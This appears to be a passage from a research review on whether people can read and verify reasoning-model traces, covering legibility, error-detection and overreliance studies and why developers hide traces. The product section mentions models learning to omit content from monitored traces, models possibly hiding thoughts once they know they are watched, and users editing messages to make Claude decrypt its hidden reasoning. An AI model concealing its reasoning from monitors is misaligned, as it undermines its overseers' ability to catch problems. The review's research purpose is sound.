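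These ratings measure how easy a text feels, and raters did not have to find mistakes, so the high scores for summaries are only partly reassuring. The prompt limited summaries to 100 words, and a summary that short can read smoothly because it leaves out the step that went wrong. This matters for products because some developers provide only summaries of the reasoning traces, which is why *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

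The same three researchers presented similar ratings at a major language-technology conference, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026). Both papers report 100 participants and the same kinds of text, and the average interpretability score for R1's traces is 3.396 in the earlier paper and 3.39 in the later one. These are almost certainly the same ratings, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first. It adds an experiment in which models learned from traces that were either verifiably correct or incorrect, always paired with the right answer. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of the test problems, and incorrect ones didn't necessarily lower accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues found something similar when they trained maze-solving models on the wrong traces.

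### Length and repetition

Raw traces are tiring to read partly because they are long. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* analysed about 84,000 traces by 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Average length ranged from 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens, and 16 to 31 percent of their sentences closely repeated an earlier one.

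A trace of 4,800 tokens is about 3,600 words of English, which takes 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Qwen3.5-27B wrote traces of nearly 29,000 tokens for olympiad problems, and each would take about an hour and a half to read at the same speed. Mathematical text also takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

Shorter traces wouldn't necessarily be easier to follow. The same paper measured how often two small language models could answer a question after being given the first part of a stronger model's trace. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models and the least repetitive traces, but its traces ranked eleventh in how much they helped the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces ranked first, despite being among the most repetitive. A likely reason is that a strong model's concise trace leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs. People may respond differently, since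 they have knowledge that a small model lacks and are reluctant to read 5,000 tokens.

Users complain that reasoning traces are hard to follow, as well as long. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models who had just looked for errors in a trace. Several said they couldn't connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. One said the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".

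The researchers also split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per trace. Of these, 1,171 made a claim that someone could check. The rest were plans, such as a proposal to try a certain approach, or comments, such as "This seems reasonable". A careful reader would therefore have to find and check about 90 claims per trace.

### Garbled and illegible traces

A long trace can be in plain language, but some traces contain text that makes no sense to a reader. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces for legibility from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout, and in the user's language). They tested five models on difficult questions in science, maths and visual puzzles. Average scores ranged from 97.3 percent of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9 percent for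 Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 percent, although it sometimes switched to Chinese. No trace scored below 2.

R1's traces get nearly full marks here but the lowest ratings from people. This difference comes mostly from the AI judge's instructions, which are to score whether a person could follow the text, with no penalty for length or for exploring wrong paths. A trace can therefore score well if every sentence is understandable, even if reading all of it would wear a person out. The judge can detect gibberish, since its scores dropped to 50 percent or less when the researchers encoded traces or filled them with nonsense.

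Emmons and colleagues also scored only traces that led to right answers. They wanted to measure legibility separately from ability, since a model may write confused text when a question is too hard for it. Excluding wrong answers leaves out the cases that matter most to users, who need to review a trace because they don't know whether the answer is right. The traces behind wrong answers may well be harder to read.

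Arun Jose (2025) found a less favourable result in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of the 14 reasoning models wrote some illegible passages before a perfectly readable answer, with the Claude models the exception. Legibility was worse on harder questions, where a user would most want to check the reasoning.

For the newest models, outsiders depend largely on what developers disclose, such as the increased language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex and the denser traces of Claude Mythos 5. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes monitoring the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still considers the traces legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score based on a standard rubric. They earlier proposed reporting the share of tokens in human language, but a trace could score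 well on that measure while using ordinary words in ways nobody understands, as OpenAI's models have done with "marinade". Until developers use the same scale, nobody can say with confidence whether traces became harder to read between 2025 and 2026.

### Finding a planted error

Studies in which people look for errors give more encouraging results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) prompted GPT-5 to lay out its reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the texts. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that combine several facts. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, marked the step they thought was wrong or said there was no error. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

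| Format | Found the right step | False alarms on correct texts | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several chains and a vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan first, then steps | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
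| Reusable template, then solution | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

The first column covers only responses that marked a particular step in a text with an error. If we also count responses that said they couldn't tell where the error was, participants flagged more than 90 percent of the texts with errors in every format. They usually noticed that something was wrong, and the format mainly affected whether they could find the error.

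Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. The counts only partly support this. People preferred the plan-first format by two votes, and its higher false-alarm rate comes from three extra responses. The gap in how often people found the right step is too large for chance in a few responses to explain, but it comes from only six texts with errors in each format.

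In the plan-first texts, none of the 12 people who found the right step could name the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. The planted errors may have been harder to describe in the plan-first format. A plan can also mention a quantity that the solution uses again later, so two people who notice the same mistake might mark different steps.

### Changing the display

The plan-first format changes what the model writes, but a developer can also keep the solution the same and change how it is displayed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 students to one of four displays of solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student judged whether ten solutions were correct and identified the step with the error in any that seemed wrong.

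| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time, with colour-coded quantities | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. The differences in accuracy among the three displays were small enough to be chance, and the differences in time were also too small to be reliable. The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for judging solutions, finding the step and time taken, which is very unlikely to be right for all three.

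A bigger problem is that nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent and beaten every group. The interactive displays may have helped people tell correct solutions from wrong ones, or just made them more willing to reject a solution. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study gives little evidence about which happened. The figures for finding the wrong step are better evidence, because people can't locate an error just by rejecting more solutions.

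Zhou and colleagues found that structure helped, while Lim and colleagues found that plain steps worked best. These results are compatible because a plan or template adds text for the reader to check, whereas the interactive displays showed the same solution with its quantities easier to trace. The displays also put a summary of the problem beside the solution, which the plain version lacked, so some of the benefit may have come from the summary.

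Two other systems apply this approach to the longer traces of reasoning models. One, Hippo (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Interactive Reasoning*), turns a DeepSeek-R1 trace into a tree of topics that the user can edit. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text version. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they could make sense of the reasoning at 5.19 with plain text and 6.44 with Hippo, and they rated the layout at 3.44 with plain text and 6.00 with Hippo.

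The questions were personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. These have no agreed right answer, so the study couldn't measure whether Hippo helps people find errors. Eleven of the 16 participants said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in normal use. A better display may lead more people to read it.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a system that searches for errors automatically. It splits a trace into sentences, checks factual claims against web searches, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The user sees a map of the trace with suspect steps in red, linked to the later steps that rely on them. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace with a wrong answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow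 from the thousands but never reduced the thousands digit.

In another trace, about a baseball player's 1977 statistics, DeepSeek-R1 gave a figure and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Someone who read only the end would not know that the figure began as a guess.

The automatic error detection is unreliable. It found 80 percent of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, with a simple prompt to judge each sentence, found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues prefer the extra flags because a user can dismiss a false one more easily than search a whole trace for a missed error. That is reasonable if users check the flags. Sixteen people rated the system 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the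 study didn't score their answers or compare them with answers from people who read plain text.

### From short solutions to raw traces

The poor results from Levy and colleagues and the good ones from Lim and colleagues can both be right, because people can be good at checking an argument but very bad at reconstructing the process that produced it. In the sprint problem, a reader can multiply 3 by 3 by 60, get 540, and compare this with the model's total without knowing which sentence prompted which.

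The good results, however, come from short texts. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' study averaged about four steps and those in Zhou and colleagues' study had four to seven, compared with 156 sentences per trace in the ReasonDiag sample. Zhou and colleagues' students were checking school arithmetic, and with plain text they took about 65 seconds per solution, or roughly 12 seconds per step. At that rate, checking 90 claims would take 18 minutes, and harder material would probably take longer.

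False alarms also add up. In Lim and colleagues' study, people wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of the correct plain-step solutions. Over about four steps, this works out at roughly 2 percent per step. If the rate stayed the same and each step were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct trace with 90 claims would be

1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.84

Real readers would be less consistent than this calculation assumes, and would probably start skimming long before the end. But it shows why we can infer little about a raw trace from a low false-alarm rate on a four-step solution.

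Errors in raw traces also differ from planted ones. A planted error sits in an otherwise clean solution, so finding it shows that the solution is wrong. Reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it many sentences later, and ReasonDiag's annotators marked these mistakes as errors too. A reader who finds one still has to work out whether the final answer depends on it. None of these studies measured how often ordinary readers succeed at this in a full trace.

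The evidence therefore favors showing users a short worked solution over the raw trace. The short solution may differ from the model's own reasoning, but readers can check it. However, participants in both studies of planted errors knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and users who get a fluent answer to their own question may not be looking.

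## Whether seeing the reasoning makes people catch errors

Outside studies that plant errors, users usually have to decide whether to accept an answer that looks fine. Several experiments test whether seeing the model's reasoning helps them decide, and the results are easy to misread.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

Suppose one group of people sees only a model's answers and accepts 70 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. A second group also sees reasoning and accepts 85 percent of the right ones and 69 percent of the wrong ones. The second group accepts more right answers, but it also falls for more wrong ones. To separate discrimination from acceptance bias, psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

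d′ = z(R) − z(W)

where R is the share of right answers that people accept and W is the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. If they accept 69 percent of the right ones and 31 percent of the wrong ones, d′ is 1.

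In the example, d′ is about 0.5 for both groups, so the reasoning didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It only made them more willing to say yes. The average of z(R) and z(W), which measures this willingness, rises from 0.26 to 0.77.

W is also the usual measure of overreliance, but a high value doesn't always mean poor judgement. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but it counts as overreliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people rely on whichever party is more likely to be right.

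### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers tested explanations of AI answers long before reasoning models existed, and mostly found that the explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people choose whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit.

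In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted in the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because following a highlighted route takes much less effort than solving the maze.

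The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no route. In the most obvious display, the line showing the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always leads to the right exit, checking adds an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

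The same reasoning predicts that people will rarely check a full trace. A trace is more like the written directions than the coloured line, and checking one could take 18 minutes. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who checks every trace spends six hours for each error found. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes 60 hours. Checking therefore becomes less worthwhile as models become more accurate, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

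In a review of earlier studies, Fok and Weld make the related argument that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful. They list 29 results. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

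Fok and Weld also point out that checking an explanation can sometimes confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the route shown through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but the exit it leads to may still be the right one. Some questions also require more than the case for the chosen answer. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, one highlighted route doesn't help much, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

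### Exam answers that people could not check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested reasoning on people who had little chance of checking it. High-school graduates saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

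Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's raw trace, a short summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The first two columns of figures are acceptance rates from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Willingness to accept |
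|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher than that of people who saw both sides. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3 percent with no explanation to 41.9 percent with traces.

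Traces are persuasive, as the researchers say. People who saw them were better at telling right answers from wrong ones but also more willing to accept answers in general. For wrong answers, the two effects cancelled out. People accepted 54 percent of wrong answers with or without the traces, so the traces did not help them avoid errors. The two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers by about the same amount without making them more willing to accept answers, so they accepted fewer wrong ones.

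These results come from only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones per group. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95 percent interval for the gain in d′ from traces runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The apparent advantage of the two-sided arguments on wrong answers comes from about seven judgements. The study can't establish that traces help, but it doesn't support the claim that they are uninformative either.

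People who couldn't solve the problem may have treated a confusing trace as a warning, which would explain how traces helped them. After judging each answer, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, and 55.8 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6 and 66.7 percent. However, some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

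People found the traces helpful only 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent for the one-sided arguments. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, without access to how R1 reached its answer. So a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation reports the model's reasoning.

The results varied with whether participants said they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they couldn't, 46.7 percent of their judgements were correct with the answer alone and 58.9 percent with a trace. When they said they knew the solution at once, 80.0 percent were correct with the answer alone and 63.6 percent with a trace. Few judgements were of this second kind, but a long trace could plausibly distract someone who only needs to compare the model's answer with their own.

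Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, which is far more than most users encounter. If a model were right 90 percent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 59 percent of the answers correctly with no explanation, 66 percent with arguments for and against, and 72 percent with traces. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 percent correctly. People would probably accept more answers from a better model, but such a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is of little use when most answers are right.

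### More trust without better scores

In a larger experiment, people worked on problems with a model instead of judging finished answers. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the American law-school admission test and required them to consult a chatbot at least once before answering each question. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

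| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is sound because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust slightly but didn't improve scores. The samples are large enough that summaries are unlikely to raise scores by more than about a quarter of a question.

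The low score with full traces is harder to interpret because this group also had a different model and interface, either of which could have lowered the score. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model. The researchers chose questions on which the two models did equally well, each getting five of the ten right. But participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well. The interface also hid the model's final answer behind a button in this group, to encourage people to think before looking.

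A total score also can't show how people handled the wrong answers. Someone who copied the model every time would get 5. A score of 6 could come from someone who relied on the model too much, keeping all five of its right answers but correcting only one wrong one, or from someone who overruled it too freely, correcting three wrong answers but abandoning two right ones.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was only 6.5 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong if they saw just the model's answer, 4.7 points higher with full traces and 6.2 with summaries. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Neither kind of reasoning helped people notice which of their own answers were wrong, and every group overestimated its total score by 1.7 to 2.4 questions.

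### Missing steps and false steps

Some flaws are much easier to see than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation described in text and a picture, along with the model's reasoning. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers left some reasoning chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. The table adds a d′ for each type of flaw, which compares how often people flagged flawed and intact chains. The last column shows how often people missed the flaw and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7.

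| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ | Missed the flaw and relied on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |

People can notice a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may not have been real failures, since a reader can fill in an obvious premise without thinking. Even so, the detection rate was well below the 90 percent or more in the study of short maths and logic solutions, where a missing or false step is easier to define.

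Omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models wrote for similar scenarios, according to GPT-5.2, which acted as judge.

Models also overlook errors when they check reasoning, especially missing steps. When the researchers gave the altered chains to six models, the models found between 30 and 68 percent of the missing steps, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. In a separate test, a prompt that described the types of error raised the share of missing steps found from 31 to 79 percent, while the share of false alarms stayed at 20 percent. Park and colleagues didn't test whether people would benefit from the same instructions.

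People who noticed a flaw agreed less with the model's judgement, averaging 3.30 out of 7, compared with 4.08 among people who missed a flaw and 4.21 among those who saw intact reasoning. Finding a flaw may have lowered their agreement, or they may have looked harder for flaws because they already disliked the moral judgement. If the second explanation is right, people look least carefully when a wrong answer agrees with what they already believe.

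Park and colleagues also varied whether the wording sounded hesitant, neutral or confident. People reported an error in 50.4, 47.0 and 40.5 percent of cases respectively, which the researchers describe as confident language suppressing error detection. But these percentages average about 46, well below the 58 percent average for the three kinds of flawed chain, so they evidently include the intact chains. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, though, which suggests that confident wording did make people miss some real flaws.

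One sentence expressing certainty or doubt can change whether people accept an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, each with a few steps of reasoning. People accepted 96 percent of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty and 84 percent when it ended with a statement of doubt. The researchers assigned these statements without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the statements were not evidence of its soundness.

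The same experiment compared correct and incorrect reasoning for the same set of correct answers, taken from a fact-checking dataset. In one example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the correct conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94 percent of answers with correct reasoning and 86 percent of answers with incorrect reasoning. Since all the answers were correct, the drop shows that bad reasoning can lead people to reject a correct answer. The experiment didn't measure whether people would reject a wrong answer.

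Everyone in this study saw the reasoning or could open it, so the results also can't show whether showing reasoning is better than showing none. The study found no significant difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request.

### Sources and conflicting statements

The evidence is clearer for explanations of factual answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. The supporting details gave reasons for the answer, much as a visible chain of thought does, but were not presented as a report of how the model had reached it.

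People who saw explanations relied more on both right and wrong answers, which is the pattern that acceptance bias produces. People who saw sources relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which can only happen if they got better at telling the two apart. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, so a user who mostly receives right answers might do better with explanations, while one who needs to avoid errors would do better with sources.

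This result fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a source gives the reader something to check the answer against. An explanation of a historical fact usually just adds more claims from the same model. A reader can test a worked calculation without outside evidence, so these results may not apply to maths.

Sources help people check an answer only if they contain the relevant evidence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support.

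Here too, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these occurred naturally in the models' output rather than being assigned to questions at random. Something else about those three questions could therefore account for part of the difference.

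If inconsistencies in a model's reasoning do help warn users of errors, polishing the reasoning before users see it could remove useful evidence. But users reading the unedited reasoning would first have to distinguish those inconsistencies from mistakes the model later corrected.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check whether claims were true, using either a language model's explanation or passages from a search system. The crowdworkers relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong, and the researchers conclude that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages. The study was small, with 16 people in each condition according to Kim and colleagues, but the larger experiment found the same problem.

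### Making people think first

If people accept answers because checking takes effort, a product could also push them to check. Psychologists call designs that do this *cognitive forcing functions*. One example makes the user wait for an explanation, which leaves time to think about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did.

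The prompts had drawbacks. People tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, though they may need the prompts least. And according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the prompts reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones, so at least part of their effect was to make people more reluctant to accept any answer.

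The button in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues was meant to work similarly, by getting people to form a tentative answer before they saw the model's. But participants read the model's trace first, and a full trace usually states the answer, so hiding the final answer afterwards does little to protect their independent judgement. In a better test, people would give their own answers before seeing any of the model's reasoning, and every group would use the same model.

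Without any prompting, 20.8 percent of participants who saw full traces and 28.6 percent of those who saw summaries described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the model's. One wrote that they "reasoned through the problem myself" while the model was working. In the full-trace group, however, participants most often described using the chatbot as their main source of answers (35.3 percent).

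### What people say they check and what they do

Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues wrote that they used the reasoning to audit the answer, examine its logic and find out where false information came from. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning helps people adjust their trust. But people can describe their own checking inaccurately, and the study didn't record which steps anyone examined. The researchers suggest tracking scrolling, clicks and reading time in later work.

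Fernandes and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about such reports. Their participants completed a questionnaire on how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who claimed to do more of this overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.18. The relationship is weak, but if the questionnaire measured careful checking, these people would be expected to overestimate by less.

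Session length is only a slightly better measure of how closely people studied the reasoning. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with answers alone, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. People who saw reasoning may have spent the extra time studying it, but they also had to answer several additional questions about it after every problem.

Recorded actions are more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people clicked on the sources they saw, partly because participants in an earlier experiment on AI search had rarely done so. In a preliminary study with 16 people, they also watched participants look for sources to verify details in ChatGPT's answers. These participants were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information. But they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they probably checked more than they would have alone.

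Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did while working with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them false information. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. In the last two tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors left in the finished work. In the survival task, they compared people's rankings with and without the chatbot.

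The logs covered clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, pauses and switches between tabs. When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes changed the text afterwards. They also tended to start a task by reading the instructions. In the survival task, they read the chatbot's response and then ranked several items on their own, while the heavy users went back to it for each item.

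These are correlations, and some rest on very few people. The researchers used an algorithm to sort short stretches of activity into 154 groups and kept 18 with clearly high or low overreliance. One of those 18 contained only seven people. Someone who knows more about a subject may both edit more and catch more errors, so making everyone edit more wouldn't necessarily help. The study also didn't vary whether people saw reasoning. Its methods could still be used to test whether a visible trace leads people to redo a calculation or look up a claim, which the experiments on reasoning leave open.

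The participants could use a search engine during the tasks, but none of the five patterns the researchers identified was a search for outside evidence. In one pattern, a failed attempt to check, nine people in the survival task paused for a long time, asked the chatbot another question and then accepted its ranking. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking for an explanation produced only more arguments for the wrong answer.

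## Evidence from products in use and from expert reviewers

Researchers decide whether people in an experiment see a model's reasoning, but for products that decision belongs to the developer. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide the raw trace from their users. Products still provide evidence that experiments can't, because users ask their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. Experts who check AI-written proofs, research and code have the same problem as these users, though they have more training and more at stake.

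### Why companies hide the trace

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating its user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write the trace freely, so it couldn't train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. It didn't want users to see a trace that might break those policies. It also considered user experience and competitive advantage.

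OpenAI's argument about monitoring fits the evidence that a model can learn to leave things out of its trace when the trace affects its reward. If OpenAI is right, hiding the trace keeps it more useful, but only to OpenAI's own monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages, and said it tries to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected to the decision as a developer who builds on these models. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its traces.

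Anthropic at first did the opposite. In February 2025 it showed users the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to make answers easier to check, according to *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). The announcement also warned that the trace could contain wrong or half-formed thoughts, might not faithfully show the model's reasoning, and could help people get around the model's safeguards. It added, more speculatively, that a model that learned in training that its thoughts were on display might start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

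Anthropic has since stopped showing raw traces, and its main stated concern is now distillation by competitors. Software that uses Claude receives each trace encrypted and sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people could edit earlier messages to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. For its newest models, Anthropic now rejects a request if the messages before a trace have been changed, unless the developer agrees to drop the trace.

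Companies have reason to hide reasoning traces whether or not the traces would help anyone check an answer, because competitors can train models even on traces that are neither faithful nor readable. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, the raw traces that readers found exhausting were usually the best text for training small models.

### What users see in late 2026

The table shows what some of the main products display. Several entries concern an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. They come from Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* and *Thinking*, OpenAI's developer guide, and Google's *Gemini の思考* ("Gemini's thinking"). The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes from a spring 2026 post on the forum Hacker News by bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team.

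| Product | What it shows of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude app | A folded "Thinking" section with a timer, which opens to show a summary |
| Claude API, newest models | Nothing, unless the developer asks for a summary |
| Claude Code | Nothing, unless the user turns on summaries |
| ChatGPT | A side panel with stages of thinking, web searches and file operations |
| OpenAI API | The number of reasoning tokens, but never the raw trace |
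| Gemini API | An optional summary |

OpenAI and Anthropic charge users for hidden reasoning tokens as output tokens. People who run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines can still see the full reasoning trace.

Anthropic's help page overstates the value of the summary when it tells users of the Claude app that reading it "can be valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". According to Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. The user therefore reads one model's account of another model's trace, and the trace itself may leave out what drove the answer. If the user replies that the summary's third point is wrong, the model that did the thinking has no record of a third point. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not help either, since several of the newest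 Claude models can refuse such requests as attempts to extract it.

### Who reads the reasoning

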